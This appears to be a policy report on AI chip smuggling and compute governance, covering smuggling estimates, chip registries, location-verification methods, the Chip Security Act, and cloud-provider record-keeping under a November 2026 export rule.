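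Epoch AI estimates the quantity in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left legitimate supply chains. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server builder Super Micro, make up nearly 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI then assumes that about 80% of this reporting is accurate and that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling:

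282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

Its median is lower, about 530,000, because it allows for the possibility that many of the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips never reached China.

The second method estimates sales by dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Both numbers are very uncertain. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then scales up the result because it assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, and blending the two methods gives roughly 660,000.

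The detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI bases it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Its range for chips is 10–80% in the main text, though a footnote says 10–60%. Lowering the rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the first estimate by eight.

The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data and methods. Several cases appear in both of Epoch AI's methods. Its dealer model follows CNAS's approach, and ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on CNAS's 2024 figure, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three. CNAS (2025) used similarly patchy evidence in a separate check. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces and calculated a total stock of about 100,000 H100s from the sellers' claims, but called the data "likely unreliable".

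Trade statistics provide evidence independent of dealers and indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since customs offices can record the same goods under different countries when the goods travel through a third country.

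C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes were among the likely direct buyers of restricted chips. These purchases may bypass the dealers that journalists can find.

Taken together, this is strong evidence that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips. The figure of 450,000 is best read as the middle of a range from about 200,000 to over a million. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries, a practice that is often legal.

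### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have counted

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, under which the US planned to count chips by country. The rule extended some form of restriction to all but 18 countries, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to start complying with most of it.

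The rule put countries from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia in a middle tier. Each could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). In H100s, the cap would have been:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

A country that bought chips that were 2.5 times as fast would have reached its cap with 20,000 of them. TPP was a suitable unit for the cap because a limit on the number of chips would have encouraged countries to buy only the fastest ones.

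The cap measured legal imports rather than the stock of chips in a country, so it would have missed smuggled chips and chips already there. It also excluded chips below the performance level at which BIS controls applied, including the H20. China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s, which Epoch AI converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the US restricted them in April 2025. A middle-tier country could have bought as many without using any of its allowance, even though they would have amounted to more than four times the cap.

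### How a chip registry would work

A registry would follow individual chips from factory to scrapyard. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run one for exports, and CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and propose a global registry as part of a system for pausing large training runs. Combining these ideas, a working registry would need something like the following steps:

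1. **Manufacture.** The chip designer enters each chip's serial number, model and peak speed. The factory's production count provides a check on the total.
2. **Assembly.** The server builder links the chip's number to the server's, since later buyers usually handle whole servers.
3. **First sale.** The seller enters the buyer, destination and export licence before shipping. The buyer confirms arrival, and until then the registry lists the chip as in transit.
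4. **Transfer.** The old and new owners both record any resale, re-export or move to another site. Renting out computing time needs no entry, because the chip stays where it is.
5. **Inventory.** The data centre periodically sends in its list of serial numbers. The list should equal the previous one, plus arrivals, minus departures and retirements.
6. **Retirement.** The owner reports a dead or scrapped chip with some proof, such as a recycler's certificate or the manufacturer's receipt for a returned part. The registry closes the record but keeps the number, so that nobody can reuse it.

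For Megaspeed, the fifth step would have immediately raised a question about 50,000 chips. But a registry depends on honest entries. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly replaced servers they had shipped to China with non-working ones that carried copied serial-number stickers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore pairs a registry with checks on where the chips are.

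Retirement is probably the easiest step to abuse. If the owner of 100,000 chips falsely reported 5% of them as broken each year, it could sell 5,000 a year without a discrepancy in its inventory. That is close to the roughly 5,600 H100s in the Li Ming case on Epoch AI's list.

Cost is a common objection to tracking chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking would need vast infrastructure and foreign cooperation, because chips sit inside servers in complicated supply chains. A registry with occasional updates would be much cheaper, and 20 million records is not many for a database. Checking entries from resellers around the world would be the expensive part. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be enough.

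Secrecy is a more serious problem. A complete registry would list every large data centre, its capacity and who had bought what, information valuable to competitors and foreign spies. The US government could keep a registry from the public, as it does export filings, but a leak would reveal far more than a leak of any one company's records. An international registry would also require governments to share this information with rivals.

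Millions of chips are already in use without a registry entry, and smugglers have no reason to register them now. This objection to a registry weakens over time. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, then one year after the registry opens, chips sold since the opening would account for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. After two years, they would account for about 84%.

Older chips could also be recorded when they change hands. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as new exports. It would not create a full registry, but the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits or inventories as security measures. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections at regular intervals would let an owner move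 evidence before the inspectors arrived.

A registry based on export law would miss most of the world's AI compute, since 72% of it is in the United States. The registry could help BIS find diverted chips, but officials would need a separate law covering domestic chips to check how much hardware an American developer has.

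## Confirming where a chip is

A registry can record where a chip should be, but someone still has to check that it is there. Even a perfect location check would not show who owns the chip or who is using it. Suppose a company in Malaysia legally imports 1,000 H100s. A location check would reveal if the chips were in Shenzhen a year later. If they stayed in Malaysia, it would not reveal that a Chinese firm had bought the importer through a shell company, or that a developer in Beijing was renting the chips over the internet.

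Tech Policy Press uses a similar example to argue against tracking. A chip in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for a US company, or an intermediary with ties to China could be using it in a training cluster. This is a good reason to check customers as well as location. Location still matters because if an advanced chip turns up in China without a licence, someone has probably broken US export law, whoever is using it.

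### Six ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare location checks that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could put into practice within about a year:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
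| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal-delay measurement | Novel | High | Not invasive |

"Novel" means that nobody currently uses the method to verify compliance with export controls, so the high ratings for return requests and signal delays are predictions. Smugglers may still be able to evade a highly rated method. Avellar and Grunewald think a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion expensive enough. They would use signal delays for continuous monitoring, video for periodic checks, and visits for the riskiest exports or when something looks wrong.

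An auditor traces documents by picking a random sample of chips and following each one from the licence and purchase order to the receiving report at the final site, checking that the parties, quantities and destinations agree. Language models could do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the tracing to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, so it would miss chips that pass through resellers.

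### On-site inspections and sampling

Before an inspection, the data centre sends the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide them. The inspectors then look for a random sample of the listed chips, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies.

They don't need to check every chip. If 1% of the chips on the list are missing, each randomly chosen serial number has a 99% chance of belonging to a chip that is present. The chance that all of a sample of 300 are present is:

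0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspectors will therefore find at least one gap about 95% of the time. The size of the site makes little difference, so 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000.

The size of the theft matters much more. If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding a gap, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%. At Megaspeed, where a much larger theft is suspected, sites appeared to hold 37% fewer chips than the company had imported. Seven random checks against the import records would have had a 96% chance of finding a gap.

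The inspectors have to choose serial numbers from the records and then look for those chips. If they picked chips from the racks instead, they would sample only chips that were there.

A gap doesn't prove smuggling, because data centres also replace chips that break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If a data centre's list is a year out of date and its chips fail at that rate, a sample of 300 will include at least one such replacement about three times in four. Without current inventory logs, inspectors could spend much of their time investigating broken chips.

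Some inspections can succeed without a list. If an inspector knows roughly how many chips a company has bought, and the company's building could not hold that many, something is probably wrong.

### The Super Micro case

Sampling fails if inspectors mistake a fake for a real chip. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors in 2026 charged three men connected with the company, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips. Replica servers with copied serial-number stickers were allegedly used to fool inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

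An inspector who only read the stickers would have found every serial number in place, whether the sample was 300 or 3,000. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them, examine the stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

A stronger test is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, which a replica doesn't have. Attestation takes longer than reading a sticker, so inspectors could read many stickers and use attestation on a smaller random sample. If replicas made up 5% of a site's equipment, 59 attestations would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

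### Cameras and returned chips

Video costs less than repeated visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. In a data centre, the auditor would control an encrypted live stream from cameras whose identity can be verified, each in view of at least one other. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee could carry a camera through the building while the auditor gave unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

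Both methods are vulnerable to AI-generated video. Unscripted requests make a fake harder to prepare, but this protection will probably weaken as real-time video generation improves.

The IAEA's history also shows the risk of inspecting only the sites that companies declare. The agency at first relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A company could likewise show inspectors a compliant data centre while sending other chips elsewhere.

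Random return requests remove the need for a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. Staff would check each chip and return it. The extra work should be small because data centres already replace broken chips. BIS could also lend replacements.

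The arithmetic for inspections also applies here, but BIS could sample from a whole country. If 1% of a country's registered chips were missing, BIS would probably discover at least one missing chip by making 300 requests. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

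### Measuring signal delay

A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip proves it is nearby. Delay-based verification, also called ping-based verification, uses this fact. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a message and measures how long the exchange takes. The chip signs its reply with its secret key so another device can't answer in its place.

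Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably a good deal closer, because cables rarely run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. But Hanoi is under 150 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within little more than a millisecond to rule out China. A useful network therefore needs landmark servers close to the chips, especially near borders.

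A fast reply can confirm a chip's approximate location, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the test is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to identify the country in most places, but not the building, so a chip could move from an approved company to a banned one across town without noticeably changing the delay.

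Avellar and Grunewald cite an IAPS estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $25,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy 500 chips. Researchers have already built a basic prototype for the H100.

Smugglers could try to manipulate the timings or tamper with the landmark servers, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that any version could be evaded. The method also works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so nobody can use it to tell whether a crate in transit is going to Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. This is a serious gap, since *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* reports that Huang told senators there are "sources of leakages" along the supply chain.

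Physical trackers can cover some of that journey. US authorities have hidden them in chip shipments that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

### CSET's comparison

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, took a stricter view of the options. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner. The report assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video, inventory software and geolocation (which includes GPS and pings) were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

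Mail-in inspections, which failed on security, seem much the same as the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald rate highly. Both groups recognise that a method needs protection against fakes. They may simply disagree about how well an embassy could provide that protection. Requiring attestation for each returned chip would probably help.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Pings detected at least as many as physical inspections in every scenario. This is good evidence that pings are the cheaper method, but it doesn't mean they would catch most smuggled chips. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations".

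The main benefit would be leads for investigators. A chip that stops replying, or replies from the wrong place, gives BIS a reason to look at a particular company. Smugglers would also have to spend money on evasion, which should deter some of them, though Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many. CSET recommends combining a ping system with a few physical inspections. That makes sense because BIS can use failed pings to choose which sites to visit, and an inspector can then find out whether the chips have gone or the network is down.

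### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers could use to monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026, it said it would make the free tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Nvidia also plans physical checks at customers' sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

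EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence combines signal delays with telemetry, the data that servers send about their own condition. Judging by CSET's criteria, the delay measurements are more trustworthy, because telemetry on its own resembles the inventory software that CSET rejected as insecure.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, only about 1% of the roughly ten million that Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the new requirement. The requirement would presumably apply to a company like Megaspeed, but apparently not to a foreign business that bought chips only for its own use.

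Nvidia's incentives are mixed, because it earns money from a chip's first sale even if the chip later ends up with a smuggler. Huang is hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to both him and the board. BIS would have better evidence if it or an independent auditor ran some of the landmark servers, so that BIS didn't have to rely on Nvidia's measurements.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported chips. His version covered export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These cover advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended version in March 2026.

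The committee's text would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", using techniques feasible when the Act becomes law.

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes this as a move from licensing paperwork to trackers on the chips themselves, but the committee's text doesn't require trackers. The department could choose pings, or it could accept periodic audits or inventories. It could also accept a statement from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A signed statement would hardly improve on the export papers that smugglers already forge, and it is hard to see how it could count as reliable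 verification.

Some opponents fear that the Act would put "kill switches" in chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring kill switches or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area). A chip company could apparently still add either one voluntarily.

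A separate rule would require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination. They would also have to report signs of tampering. These reports would give BIS useful leads, but possibly more than it could investigate. If one chip in 1,000 went unconfirmed long enough to require a report, a million exported chips would produce 1,000 reports. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, cracking down on smuggling is already almost impossible with BIS's current resources.

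Rehman, who has no legal background, compared the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue the rule on reporting failures and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
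| Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman suspects that industry lobbying caused the delays. The department may act sooner, and a year isn't obviously too long to set up a new inspection or ping system. Four years for stronger mechanisms is harder to defend. If sales keep growing at the current rate, over 97% of all computing power sold by then will have been sold after the Act passed, and nearly all of it could lack the better protection. The Act also lets the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, but doesn't require it.

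The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The requirements are new, since no government has required location checks on this scale. The claim that they may be infeasible is less convincing, because the bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law and lets the department use ordinary inspections.

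Nvidia's staff reportedly disagreed with the association in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so the only source for the quotation is Foster's memory. Nvidia's announcement a few weeks later makes his account more plausible.

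CSIS raises a different concern, that foreign buyers may stop trusting US technology if it comes with built-in controls. Losing those customers could cost much more than the landmark servers. That argument is stronger against mechanisms that can disable a chip than against a check that only measures how far away it is.

Congress is close to a decision on chip export bills. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, negotiators released the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, as Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till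 Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), both chambers still had to hold final votes, and Bloomberg expected the measures to pass within days. The deadlines in the table come from the March text, which the negotiators were free to change. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises attaching the Act to the defence bill because doing so has limited debate about it. The criticism is reasonable because the Act leaves its most important choice, the method of verification, to the Commerce Department.

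Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further, requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

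## What cloud providers can see and report

A cloud provider has to know which customer to bill for a chip, whereas a location check can't show who is using it. The provider's business records therefore contain much of what a regulator would want to know about rented compute. For years, US law did little to make providers collect more information than their business required or show their records to officials. That began to change on 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule on supplying compute to Chinese companies took effect.

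### What a provider knows

| Record | Why the provider keeps it | What it shows about AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Billing and fraud checks | Who signed the contract and who pays |
| Allocation logs | Scheduling machines | Which chips a customer had, where and for how long |
| Invoices | Charging customers | Total chip-hours, as a check on the logs |
| Network layout and traffic | Keeping the service fast | Whether the chips worked together as one cluster |
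| Power draw | Managing electricity and cooling | How hard the chips were working |

The provider normally doesn't know what code the customer ran, what data it used or what the model is for. Contracts and encryption keep the provider out of customers' files, and large customers often rent whole machines and install their own software. A customer may state a purpose when it signs up, but the provider can rarely verify this. Sometimes the provider doesn't know who is using its chips. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips and rents them out to ten firms, the provider's invoice names only the reseller.

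Chip-hours don't show how many projects a customer ran, so the provider's total for a customer is only an upper limit on the compute it supplied for any one model.

Patterns of use can help a provider tell whether a customer is training an AI model. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, so power draw stays high and the chips constantly exchange data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

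Even with that accuracy, most of the jobs the software flags can be false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. The provider could avoid most of these false alarms by looking only at very large jobs, but nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their training as something else.

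### "Governing Through the Cloud"

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for using these records. It proposes four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against customers who break the rules. Record keeping and verification matter most for tracking compute.

As a record keeper, a provider would record who its large customers are and how much compute each uses, and would report some of this to the government. As a verifier, it would compare a customer's statements with its own records. For example, a developer might declare a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after keeping a single cluster busy long enough to perform 8 × 10²⁵. The provider could tell officials that the discrepancy needed an explanation, though it would not know that the declaration was false.

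The proposal's main attraction is that providers wouldn't have to read anyone's code or data. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can work out the type of workload and the amount of compute from information they mostly have already. A regulator would also supervise far fewer companies than if it dealt with every customer. Providers have less reason than developers to understate a model's compute, though they do want to keep their biggest customers happy.

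*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim. Providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, which would trigger warnings when it reached set fractions of a legal threshold.

Totals are of little use if the customer is a shell company, so the proposal also depends on know-your-customer (KYC) checks. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a thorough check on a chip buyer would collect its registered name and number, parent companies, owners and their shares, directors, intended use of the chips, and the addresses where it will install them. The seller would then screen the names against US sanctions and export blacklists. A cloud provider could do much the same for its large customers.

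A provider could also compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business. A biology laboratory that rents an unusually large amount of compute would prompt questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a front company with a plausible business. They rate thorough KYC checks as medium. Screening software is limited by the quality of its ownership data, and a check before the sale doesn't reveal what happens afterwards.

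### The January 2024 proposal

The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to write rules for US cloud companies with foreign customers. The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the actual owners of an account, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. They would not have had to report a US developer, however large its model.

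The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, the proposal lost its basis for requiring reports on training. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could probably revive them without the training reports.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the 2023 order as evidence that reporting by cloud providers is feasible in practice. That seems too generous, because the order told officials to propose rules, and cloud companies apparently never had to file the planned reports on foreign customers.

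### From free rental to customer lists

For years, export controls largely left cloud services alone. In January 2009, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could therefore rent one in a third country. One exception was that Americans might need a licence to help train a model for a Chinese company if they knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

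BIS found it easier to attach conditions to the chips. For example, its validated end users must report twice a year, listing the data centre's chips and describing its current compute, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

A January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China went further by requiring the exporter to send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and a list of intended cloud users in countries including China, Belarus and Cuba, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Chinese buyer must also vet its own customers and keep out any with links to foreign militaries, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS would struggle to check the list of users without help from the buyer and probably from the Chinese government.

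### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to compute rented in other countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the party making the transaction has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data centre that will give certain companies direct or indirect access to a "significant volume of computing power". These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts. BIS will decide applications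 case by case.

A volume is significant above 12 million TPP, the unit that US export rules use for processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This threshold is low. At $25,000 each, 760 H100s cost about $19 million. The 2023 executive order's threshold for reporting a cluster was about 65 to 135 times as high, depending on the number format. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers Chinese customers far too small to train a model that would fall under California's law.

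Several other provisions determine how far it reaches:

- **Linked sites.** The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources and workloads as a unified whole.
- **Changes of use.** If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, it needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export.
- **Existing customers.** A data centre that was already providing such a service must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
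- **Recommender systems.** The licence requirement doesn't apply to the commercial systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.
- **Mixed equipment.** A company can't escape the rule by building a US chip into a mostly foreign server.

The threshold measures capacity rather than work done. A Chinese-owned company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below it while performing about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, whereas one that rented 800 for a week would be above it after only 1.9 × 10²³. If BIS combines all the Chinese-owned companies at one site, a provider could exceed the threshold with a few dozen small clients. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

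The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control. Its summary of the rule describes checks and licences but does not mention regular reports of how much compute each customer used. To show compliance, a provider would need to record each customer's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips available to that customer, and any links between sites. Export regulations generally require companies to keep their records for five years.

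The summary does mention a reporting duty in another part of the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the exporter files certain reports and the recipient is a US company or has a US parent.

The rule controls the chip, not the rental service, so BIS could act without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency explicit power over remote access. Wiley Rein's alert describes the change as narrowing the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. But a chip that never leaves the United States is not an export, so the rule doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia. This gap is large because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

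The treatment of existing customers may cause disputes. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that chips for companies with Chinese parents needed a licence, but told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their existing activities. Less than six months later, some of those operators had 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

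### A compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much compute a provider has supplied to each customer. Take a customer that rented 11,700 H100s for 100 days, or 2,400 hours:

1. **Collect the records.** The provider gathers its allocation logs and invoices and links each entry to a unique customer number. It adds measurements of utilisation or power draw if it has them.
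2. **Convert chip time into operations.** The provider uses the same hardware formula that developers use. With 40% utilisation, the result is 11,700 × 2,400 × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. **Add up the customer's jobs and check them against the bill.** The logs contain about 28.1 million chip-hours, so the invoices should too. If the customer paid for 35 million, some jobs are missing from the logs.
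4. **Report the total.** Twice a year, the provider sends each customer's total and the supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald would limit the audits to heavy users in places with a high risk of prohibited uses. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium.

Utilisation is again the least certain number, and a provider that can't measure it may use a standard assumption. BIS could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring providers to report chip-hours and chip types alongside the FLOP total. Timing is another weakness, since a 100-day training run could begin and end between two reports.

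To enforce the November rule, the auditor would also have to find a customer's peak chip allocation in the logs, because total operations don't show how many chips the customer could use at once.

### One model, three providers

A developer can train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without any provider seeing a run of that size. Suppose it rents from three companies:

| Who | What the compute was for | FLOP | Share of a 10²⁶ threshold |
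|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | First half of pre-training | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| Provider B | Second half of pre-training | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| Provider C | Reinforcement learning | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| Developer | The whole model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |

This arrangement is legal and not unusual. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several providers, and a developer may switch because another company has newer chips or a lower price. The three data centres don't need a fast connection because the stages happen one after another, and the developer only has to copy the model between them. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each is two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in under half an hour. The extra data needed to resume training might make the transfer several times larger.

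A developer that splits training across cloud providers knows the total compute and must meet its own legal duties, such as those in California. The split matters only if the developer doesn't report it, because each provider's records would then be accurate but none would show a model above the threshold.

The November rule has a similar gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, or 2,100 in all, without any of them passing 12 million TPP. Connecting the sites to train one model might make them "linked" under the rule, but the company could run separate jobs at each site instead.

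### Sharing records between providers

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers should share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They cite section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects US financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing.

A regulator could run the system for cloud providers. Each provider would send it the identity and ultimate parent of any customer above a trigger, along with that customer's chip-hours by month and chip type. The regulator would then add up the chip-hours for each parent company. In the example, it would find about 84 million H100-hours, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If all three providers had instead converted their chip-hours to FLOP at a standard 30% utilisation, the sum would have been 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold.

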